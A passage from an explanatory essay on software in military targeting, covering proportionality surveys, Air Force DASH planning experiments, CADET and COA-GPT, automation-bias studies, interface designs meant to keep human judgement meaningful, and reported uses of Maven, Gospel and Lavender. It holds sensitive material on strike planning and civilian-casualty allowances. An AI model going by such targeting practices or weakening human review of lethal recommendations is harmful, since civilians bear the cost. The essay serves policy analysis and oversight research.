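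Each participant read about two attacks in an imaginary war, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. According to the descriptions, the same advantage could not be gained with less harm, so only proportionality was left to judge. Participants who considered the target legitimate were then asked how many civilian deaths would be permissible. They could answer that the attack was permissible only if no civilians died, with almost any number of civilian deaths, or up to a number they specified. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer.

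Academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, which suggests they understood the principle. On average they also accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. But the numbers they gave varied enormously.

| Most civilian deaths accepted | Academics | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Headquarters**, median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Middle half of answers | 50 to 500 | 30 to 200 | 10 to 100 |
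| **Air base**, median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Middle half of answers | 15 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 12 to 100 |

The table covers only people who gave a number. For the headquarters, they included just 66 academics and 99 officers. The officers' average was 11,448, but a single answer of one million would explain most of that, so the medians are more informative.

Suppose a forecast correctly predicted that an attack on the headquarters would kill 100 civilians. These officers would still disagree about whether to attack, because about a quarter of them would accept no more than 30 deaths and another quarter would accept 200 or more, almost seven times as many. The decision could therefore depend more on which officer was on duty than on whether the forecast was wrong by a factor of two.

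American academics and officers tended to accept more deaths than their counterparts from other countries, and disagreed more among themselves. Statman and colleagues divided the width of the middle half of the answers by the median, and treated a ratio of 1 or less as reasonable agreement. No group's ratio was that low for either target. For the headquarters, the ratio was lowest among academics from outside the United States, at 1.15, and highest among American officers, at 5.43. Officers with and without combat experience gave similar answers.

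The experiment also tested whether a number can influence the judgement, by first asking some participants whether the attack would be permissible if it killed 30 civilians. This question affected the limits that academics and the public gave, but Statman and colleagues found no effect among officers. The result gives some support to the fear that people will shift their judgements towards a number on a screen or a casualty threshold. Officers may be more resistant, or there may have been too few of them to reveal the effect.

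Officers would probably disagree less over a real attack. The participants did not know how much destroying the headquarters would achieve, so some may have imagined a day's disruption and others the end of the war. In a reply published with the 2019 report, the Israeli legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer suggests that such differences account for part of the spread, which would mean that some of the disagreement was about prediction.

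People may also agree more about right and wrong than about numbers. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein found that Americans largely agreed on how outrageous a company's conduct was but set very different sums as punishment. Officers might similarly agree on which of two attacks was worse, even if they disagreed about the highest acceptable number of deaths. A better test would give officers the forecast and expected advantage of a specific attack and ask whether they would approve it.

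### Software, guidance or an open standard

Software could reduce such disagreement by applying the rule the same way for every officer, but someone would have to specify how many deaths a given advantage could justify. Sulitzeanu-Kenan says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be." If a program used the officers' median of 50 for the headquarters, many officers would find it far too permissive or far too strict. Software trained on American officers' choices might also allow more deaths than software trained on Israeli officers' choices.

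Software could make people more consistent without deciding how many civilian deaths a target justifies. For example, when an officer is considering an attack that would kill six civilians, it could remind her that last week she refused to attack a more valuable target, a launcher, because four would have died. She would then have to consider whether there is a good reason for the difference.

Kremnitzer prefers clearer guidance. He would permit an attack only if its realistic military advantage significantly outweighed the civilian harm, which is stricter than the present rule. He also suggests that commanders ask what losses among their own civilians they would consider justified if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. Where possible, he would have them express the advantage in lives saved on both sides, so that they compare lives with lives. This would make the valuation easier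 but the prediction harder, because estimating how many lives destroying the launcher would save requires forecasting whether the supply flights would succeed and how many people in the town would die without them.

Amichai Cohen, another Israeli legal scholar, replies that the rule was never meant to produce a number. In his view, it protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate what went wrong. He points out that in the few cases where international courts have convicted people of violating proportionality, the attackers had also failed to take precautions. Commanders can follow these duties much more reliably than they can agree on a limit. But the duties cannot settle a case like the one in the experiment, where the attackers have taken every precaution and still expect 100 civilians to die.

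Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan would keep the rule, because experts can still recognise harm that is plainly excessive. They suggest that in doubtful cases states might hold back unless their existence is threatened. A later article, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), proposes looking at the rule through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who decides.

The experiment supports guidance and precautions more than machine valuation, because the participants disagreed about a value for which software has no independent evidence. But it also weakens the claim that a person's approval is a dependable safeguard, since the decision depends so much on who that person is. It does not affect the ICRC's argument from responsibility, which does not assume that people agree.

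### The same advice from a person or a machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested whether the source of the information affects the decision. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged proposed strikes using a replica of a real targeting system. They were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would harm many civilians. According to Shereshevsky, the difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study found no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

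The participants' caution may have been reasonable, because an officer needs to be more certain when a mistake would do more harm. If officers have less confidence in software than in a colleague, the difference should matter most when many civilians are at risk. If officers can see the evidence behind a recommendation, they can judge it on its merits, which is what the ICRC asks for.

The human judgements were not neutral either. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the study's abstract, and a reader's comment below it reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. None of these traits changes the expected harm or the military advantage.

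### What current policy reserves for people

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), does not cover most decision support. It applies only to weapon systems, so it excludes a separate program that only ranks targets for a planner. The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise this judgement by deciding where and when to activate a weapon, so a person does not have to approve every attack.

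The 2023 wording is provisional. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

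CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more limited update. The broader definition could extend the directive's testing requirements to software that helps to choose targets. But officials would then have to decide which software counts as a weapon system, since even a shared spreadsheet can help planners choose targets.

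The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. The draft would take a more direct approach by writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and requiring systems to leave commanders and operators with ultimate responsibility for the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without such judgement, which would cover decision support. But the draft does not define what that judgement would involve, so an officer who spent an hour on a plan and one who spent ten seconds could both claim to have exercised it.

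American targeting doctrine covers decision support indirectly. Under the Army's manual, the commander approves the list of high-payoff targets, whatever tools the staff used to prepare it. This makes the commander answerable for the list, but software could still do almost all the analysis behind it.

International talks have a similar gap. States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their draft text of May 2025 calls for human judgement and control suited to the context, but only for autonomous weapons. Resolution 79/239, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024, covers military AI in general and affirms that existing international law applies to it. The UN held further exchanges on military AI in June 2026, and Human Rights Watch urged states to use them to clarify how the law applies.

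Blanchard and Bruun say states could bring decision support into the talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for it, or make no special arrangements. They see a case for each but recommend considering a separate process that draws on what states have learned about human oversight of autonomous weapons. Treating the two kinds of system entirely separately would still be risky. If a rule applied only to weapons that attack without human intervention, an armed force could avoid it by adding a button for an operator to press before each attack, even if the operator had no time to consider whether the civilian harm would be excessive.

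## Experiments with people and machines planning attacks

Air battle managers decide which aircraft go where during an operation and what they attack. In 2025 the US Air Force began testing how much of this work software could do, in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each experiment, several companies and a team of Air Force programmers spend about two weeks writing tools for one part of the job, and battle managers try them in a simulated battle.

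### The DASH experiments of 2025

| Experiment | What the software had to do | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 (April) | Propose actions that were possible, permissible and desirable | Crews decided seven times faster with software | Error rates similar to people's |
| DASH-2 (July) | Choose weapons for a target that someone had already identified | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against people's 3 in 16 minutes | Error rates similar to people's, but some plans unworkable |
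| DASH-3 (September) | Draft a whole course of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans workable, against 48% of people's |

In DASH-1, American and Canadian battle managers worked with tools from four companies and the Air Force team. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions as people did alone. The battle managers first fought a battle without the software and then a similar one with it, so practice may explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it.

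The reported gain in speed in DASH-2 depends on the measure. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a figure of about 400 times, based on the average time per plan. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, as saying recommendations came 16 times faster.

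The 400-fold figure doesn't include the time someone needs to check the plans. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and at that rate about 90 of every 300 would be invalid.

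Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, gave an example of an unworkable plan in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software had chosen an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. This is an error of prediction, because a kill probability measured in clear weather doesn't apply on a cloudy day. It is harder to notice than a plan that sends tanks on an air mission, because an officer has to know both the weapon and the weather.

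DASH-3 added British battle managers and harder problems, such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports the results, and the percentages refer to plans that the Air Force considered "viable and tactically valid".

Comparing the best tool with people in general favours the software. If seven tools each had a true rate of 85% and produced 30 plans, luck alone would raise the best score to about 93% on average. Luck cannot explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but Henley does not give the other tools' scores, which would show whether 97% was typical.

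Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives other reasons for the gap. The battle managers mostly knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. They had to work with approximate performance data instead of the classified figures they were used to. Both sides received about 20 pages of background, which people, unlike the best software, tended to forget under pressure. The company with the best tool had also reorganised the spreadsheets and reworked the text so that its software could use them.

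Real battles overload people too, so the pressure was a fair part of the test. Planners are less able to count on tidy data in war. The simulation could not fully represent weather, and the organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand, so the 97% is weak evidence that anyone had fixed the problem with infrared weapons and cloud.

The 48% chance that a person's plan is workable may not be much of a handicap, because a commander usually needs only one good plan. If a team drafts three plans and each independently has a 48% chance of being workable, there is an 86% chance that at least one is. But someone still has to recognise a workable plan, and the people who drafted them are in a poor position to do so.

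### Earlier planning tests

The Air Force itself judged the plans in DASH-3, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense mentions any attempt to hide which ones came from software. Researchers were more careful about this in the early 2000s, when they tested CADET, the rule-based Army planning tool. CADET expanded a commander's outline into a detailed plan, which could contain as many as 500 actions with timings, routes, expected losses and enemy reactions.

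*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial based on five attacks from Army exercises. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans by staff officers and plans by the program CADET that a retired officer had lightly edited. The organisers did not tell the judges how the plans were made. They retyped some of the staff's plans to look machine-made and added spelling mistakes to some of CADET's.

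CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the staff's averaged 4.4. This is not evidence that either was better, nor strong evidence that they were equal, because the grades varied widely and there were only about 18 of each kind. The true averages could easily differ by a point in either direction.

The saving in time was much clearer. Ground, Kott and Budd (2016), in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, estimate that four or five officers took three to four hours to produce a staff plan, or about 16 hours of work in all. With CADET, one person spent about 20 minutes and the program ran for less than two minutes. This cut the wait for a plan about tenfold and the total work about fortyfold, not counting the time to enter the commander's outline.

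In a separate Army experiment, one team of eight officers planned by hand and another used a set of tools that included CADET. The second team was much faster and its plans were about as good. In *AI on the Battlefield*, Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002) concluded that the experiment had dispelled concerns that such tools would harm the creative side of war. One team of each kind is weak evidence for that conclusion.

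Language models later made it possible to draft plans without writing a rule for each kind of task. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on a river crossing in a military adaptation of the game StarCraft II. The model received the mission, a description of the bridges, the position of every unit on both sides and extracts from Army doctrine. Within seconds it gave each of 16 friendly units one order, which the unit followed for the whole battle.

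The best version scored 3.4% lower on average than a human expert, who could change orders throughout the battle. Friendly forces also lost more units under the model's plans, perhaps because nobody could adjust the plans once the fighting began. The enemy mostly held fixed positions and fired at whatever came within range, so planners had little need to predict its responses. Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that the 3.4% gap is now only of historical interest.

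### The aims came from people

All these tests gave the software an aim. In DASH-3, the 20 pages of background included the commander's intent, which stated what the operation was meant to achieve, and the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. Because the software was given written priorities and many of the predictions as numbers, its main task was to combine them into a plan.

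A workable plan can also pursue the wrong target. An attack on a minor radar might use suitable aircraft, enough fuel and the right missile, but waste a sortie that the commander needed against the launchers. The published percentages do not show how often the evaluators rejected a plan for this reason.

In DASH-2, someone had already chosen the target, so the software was solving a version of the weapon-target assignment problem. It ranked its options by the commander's intent, but the reported error rates don't separate errors in that ranking from technical errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

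The scoring in COA-GPT makes the value judgements easier to see. A plan gained 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and each friendly unit that crossed a bridge, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or driven back across a bridge. Losing a tank therefore cancelled out destroying one infantry unit. A plan that lost nine units to destroy ten still gained points, though a commander who expected another battle the next day might have rejected it.

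The model's scores also rose after the researchers gave it two standard instructions, one to send its aircraft against the enemy's aircraft and one to send most of its ground units towards the enemy's artillery. Because these instructions set target priorities, the best scores measure how well the model carried out priorities that people had chosen, rather than how well it could choose them itself.

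DASH-1 came closest to testing valuation, because its tools had to work out which actions were desirable. But Henley gives only one comparison of error rates, covering the whole task. A tool could do well in that comparison by correctly identifying which aircraft had enough fuel and which attacks the rules of engagement allowed, even if it assessed importance badly.

A DASH experiment in July 2026 posed harder choices. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the rules of engagement changed during the battle, and that Ohlund wanted participants to weigh trade-offs in problems with no perfect answer. Henley gives no figures for speed or quality. To measure valuation, the organisers could run the same battle under two aims and have commanders rank the targets before they see the software's list.

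### How people treat advice

If people set the priorities and software makes the plans, someone has to notice when a plan is wrong or does not fit the priorities. Automation bias makes people less likely to notice. Its opposite is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the advice was correct.

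People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This understates the advice's influence, because people had no reason to change answers the adviser agreed with. If half the advice was wrong, as the design suggests, it would have contradicted participants about half the time, and they would have changed their answers in nearly half of those cases.

People followed a human adviser slightly more often than an AI program when the adviser was well tested, but they followed the program more often when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20% of the time after advice from a program, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most.

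Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. If they are right, a short course might make officers rely on software more, and only thorough training would correct this. But they compared people who already differed in experience, so the result does not show what training would do. The estimate for the most experienced people also comes from very few participants.

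The larger problem is that the participants were members of the public who were bad at the task. In the practice rounds they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is almost guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what makes people follow advice than of whether they follow it too much.

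Experts can also follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists did much worse than very experienced ones when the suggestion was wrong.

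The Israeli military personnel in *Black Box Warfare*, by contrast, showed no automation bias and were warier of software than of human intelligence officers. They were judging strikes that might kill civilians, which probably made them more careful than someone reading a routine scan. They also knew when information came from software and could treat that as a reason to doubt it. An officer who uses the same program for every decision may stop noticing that the information comes from software.

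An organisation can also build reliance on machines into its routines. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot air defence system killed three people. The system's automated tracking and identification failed, and established practice favoured its automatic settings. Better judgement by individual operators might have helped, but someone senior had to change the practice.

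### When recommendations arrive as one

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tools into a single workflow. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that one tool identified what had appeared on the battlefield, another matched weapons and other capabilities to it, and a third drafted courses of action. Different companies wrote the tools, and a program called an orchestrator passed data between them. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team completed five or six tasks in the time one had taken before. Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way and gave no figure for the share of workable plans.

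Linked tools can pass on errors that nobody sees. If each of the three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. Suppose an officer can catch and correct half of the errors in any output she checks. If she checks all three outputs, each step is right 95% of the time after her corrections, and the whole plan is right 86% of the time. If she sees only the final plan and can catch only the last tool's errors, the plan is right 77% of the time.

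A merged recommendation also makes it slow to disagree with part of a plan. Suppose the screen shows "attack the launcher with aircraft 4" and the officer agrees about the aircraft but would rather attack a radar. If she can only accept or reject the recommendation, changing the target means rejecting the whole plan and making her own, which took people about 19 minutes in DASH-3. Suppose the software's plan is worth 70 points to her, and her own would be worth 100 now but loses 2 points for every minute of delay. After 19 minutes her plan is worth only 62, so she should accept the software's plan even though she disagrees with its target.

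Anyone who looked at the record would see only that she approved the launcher. If this happened often, officers would appear to share the software's priorities, and developers who trained new software on those approvals would reinforce those priorities.

A longer list of options does not necessarily give her more say. With 300 options for a problem, she may look only at the top five, and all five may be attacks on the launcher with different weapons. The software would then have chosen the target and left her to choose the weapon. This is nearly the reverse of the proposal that machines should predict outcomes and people should judge their value.

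The pressure to accept also grows with the number of tasks. If Sochia's team spends an hour on six tasks instead of one, it has about ten minutes for each. That may be enough, but only if the software has done the tedious work.

### Designs that keep the parts separate

The simplest remedy is to let people change one part of a plan without discarding the rest. If the officer could replace the launcher with the radar and have the software redo the plan in a minute, she would get 98 points instead of 70. COA-GPT worked in roughly this way, revising its plan when a person typed a correction in ordinary language. Scores improved after such corrections, although the researchers had written the instructions beforehand and used the same two for every plan.

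In another design, people give their own answer before seeing the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with a delay before the advice appeared and a button that people had to press to see it. The 199 participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. They relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they were simply shown the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so military officers might look for ways around them.

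Asking people for their own answer before showing them an AI's advice can make them less likely to follow good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first does not guarantee independent judgment, since everyone in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment did so and many still changed their answers to follow the advice. No group in that experiment saw the advice first, so the effect of the order in a military task remains unknown.

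Whether an officer should answer first depends on the kind of judgement. Suppose software identifies launchers correctly 90% of the time and an officer does so 70% of the time, with independent errors. If she answers first and then gives way in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, the final answer is right 80% of the time, which is worse than accepting every answer from the software. Target priorities don't carry this risk, because her ranking is the information the software needs. It therefore makes more sense to ask her to rank the targets first than to have her guess a kill probability that engineers have already measured.

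A planner could rank targets using a table with a row for each target. Separate columns would give the probability that the object is what it seems, the kill probability and the expected civilian harm, and she would fill in each target's value herself. The software could then combine the columns and show how the plan changes if she changes a value. She could see whether she disagreed with the plan's factual estimates or with its priorities.

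Some evidence suggests that showing probabilities helps. In a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, 30 pilots in a simulator used a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a wrong response. But in a 2020 experiment on predicting people's incomes, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that confidence scores made trust more appropriate without making the final decisions more accurate. For accuracy to improve, people also need information that the machine lacks.

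Officers had trouble following CADET's plans, even though it displayed them in the table format that Army staffs normally use. Kott and colleagues suggest that people can use such a table as shorthand for their own thinking but have difficulty following someone else's thinking from it. If so, an officer who has helped to build a plan will check it better than one who sees it only at the end, even if both look at the same screen.

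Explanations are a weaker remedy. DefenseScoop reported that the tools in DASH-2 often gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident. But a fluent reason for using an infrared weapon would make a plan more convincing even if cloud made the weapon unsuitable. Listing the software's assumptions, such as clear weather, would help more because the officer could check them against the forecast.

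The orchestrator is a convenient place for such checks because it already passes each tool's output to the next. The Air Force could have it stop after identification, and again before a weapon is chosen, until an officer confirms the target and its priority. Two one-minute stops would take up a fifth of a ten-minute task, and they might take too long if a missile will arrive in three minutes.

None of the published DASH results compares two ways of presenting the same recommendation. The Air Force could test this fairly cheaply by planting faulty plans in an exercise. Some plans would contain a technical error, such as the wrong sensor for the weather, and others would include a target that does not serve the commander's aim. Half the crews would see a single recommendation, while the other half would see its predictions and priorities separately. Comparing the share of each kind of fault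 that the two groups caught would show whether the separate display helped crews check predictions, priorities or both.

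## What happened in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

Armed forces have also used targeting software in real attacks. Journalists, monitoring groups and official inquiries have pieced together part of what followed in Somalia, Gaza and Iran. This evidence is much weaker than experimental evidence, because nobody fought the same war with and without the software and the armed forces keep most of their records secret.

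### Somalia after Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Its first product was a set of computer-vision models that detect people, vehicles and other objects in footage. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after protests and Palantir replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts video, radar, satellite images and text on one screen. "Maven" can therefore mean either the models that detect objects or the larger system that people use to plan attacks.

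*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines what happened in Somalia after the models arrived. The analysis, which Airwars published with The Intercept, takes its dates from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). According to Manson, in December 2017 the models reached Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces. Developers had already trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

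The analysis compares the two years before that month with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures, and the last row of the table is derived from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
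| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. If the true risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 roughly a quarter of the time. Deaths per strike is an even less stable measure, since one attack that kills many people can change it a lot.

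The rules for strikes also changed. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump had designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

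A fairer test would leave out the first 15 months of the earlier period and compare the strikes from March to December 2017 with those that followed. If the number of strikes had already jumped by the summer of 2017, Maven could not have caused that jump. Even this test would not isolate the software's effect, because the Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used it.

The casualty records also have problems. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the data collectors changed partway through the later period. The same page gives an estimate of 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions over the whole campaign since 2007. The low end of that range is below the 104 deaths in the table, even though the table covers only four years. The table counts alleged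 strikes, so it may include some that the Americans probably did not carry out.

The military's own count is much less useful. The Intercept (2020) reported that U.S. Africa Command had admitted to two civilian casualties in more than a decade of attacks in Somalia, although its internal documents listed allegations of at least 18 in the first half of 2019.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, although its supporters have claimed both. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The figures also cannot establish that Maven increased the harm, and the article acknowledges that other factors contributed.

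### A van that only the software noticed

One attack in Syria gives a better idea of how Maven could affect a decision. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of the Islamic State group, near the village of Barisha. They aimed most of their surveillance at the compound. Manson reports that Maven's models detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

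A survivor called Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The U.S. military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If this account is correct, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander made the separate decision that the people in it were a threat. In such cases, better detection can lead to more deaths even if officers' judgement is no worse, because they have more vehicles to judge. Suppose they wrongly judge one civilian vehicle in 50 to be hostile. They would make two such mistakes if they noticed 100 civilian vehicles, and six if software showed them 300.

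The early models made many mistakes of their own. According to Manson, the first generation correctly detected objects less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. These figures are not specific to Somalia, and they are too old to be much use for judging current models.

In Somalia, Maven's known role was to find objects. Commanders and the administration decided which groups to attack and how much risk to civilians was acceptable. The time officers spent checking each detection is unknown, but there were 153 strikes in two years, or about one every five days, so the number of attacks can hardly have forced them to rush. Manson quotes Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, as calling the campaign "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

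Checking became even harder in 2025, when Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). The US had launched at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the end of November, already well above the average of about 77 a year in the two years after Maven arrived.

### Gaza: Gospel and Lavender

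Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and its Lavender system identifies people as suspected members of armed groups. In the Georgia Tech article, Lindsay classifies both as decision support systems. Most of what is publicly known about how Israeli forces used them comes from anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call.

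The best-known figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, who told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 11-day war of May 2021, he said, a new system produced 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them. That would be a 730-fold increase in the daily rate, but the comparison overstates the software's effect. The 50 came from ordinary years and the 100 from a war, when the army had more analysts and sensors on the task and probably looser standards for what was worth attacking.

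The war that began in October 2023 was much bigger. The Israeli military said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. On its website, it described Gospel as a tool that quickly produces recommendations for an analyst, with the goal that the machine's recommendation completely match the analyst's own identification. A high rate of agreement could mean that the system is accurate or that analysts have stopped disagreeing with it.

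Abraham's April 2024 article on Lavender draws on the accounts of six officers, who said that the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. It learned from the characteristics of known militants, such as their phone use and contacts. Some of the people it marked were police officers, civil defence workers or relatives of militants. Others had the same name as a militant or were using a phone that had once belonged to one.

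About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was correct for about 90% of them. The army then approved its general use. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Whether it held is unknown, because the army has not published the sample or the definition of a militant that the checkers used. Operators also changed the threshold score for marking someone, and the 90% rate does not apply at thresholds lower than the one checked.

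One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly making sure that it belonged to a man. At that speed, one person would need about 206 hours to check 37,000 names. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 6,200 hours, which 50 analysts could complete in 16 eight-hour days. The army may not have had 50 analysts to spare, and some targets would have moved in the meantime. But commanders decided how many people to assign and how quickly they wanted the names, and nothing about the software required a 20-second check.

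### Policies that the software did not set

Abraham's sources said that before the war, the army had allowed attacks on militants in their homes only for a small number of senior commanders. In October 2023 it extended this to all members of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. The officers said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander.

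In December 2024, The New York Times reported from its own investigation that the Israeli military had issued a similar order on 7 October 2023. The order let mid-ranking officers approve attacks that each endangered up to 20 civilians. In earlier wars with Hamas, the limit had sometimes been five and only rarely ten or more. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the 7 October attack but said its forces had followed the law throughout.

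These allowances can lead to many more civilian deaths than Lavender's errors. Suppose the army attacks ten people whom Lavender has marked, and each attack kills that person and also the maximum of 20 civilians. If Lavender is 90% accurate, nine of the ten are militants, so the attacks kill nine militants and 201 civilians, one of whom was marked by mistake.

| | Civilian deaths | Militants killed | Civilian deaths per militant |
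|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accuracy, 20 civilians per attack | 201 | 9 | 22.3 |
| 100% accuracy, 20 civilians per attack | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| 90% accuracy, 5 civilians per attack | 51 | 9 | 5.7 |

Perfect identification would reduce civilian deaths per militant by about a tenth, while lowering the allowance to five would reduce them by about three quarters. The allowance was a maximum, so real attacks will often have killed fewer people. Still, if the reported figures are roughly right, the value judgment people made when they set the allowance in October 2023 mattered much more than the machine's accuracy.

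Software also predicted how many civilians were in each house. According to Abraham's sources, the army took the number of people who lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half the neighbourhood had left, the army counted a house with ten pre-war residents as containing five.

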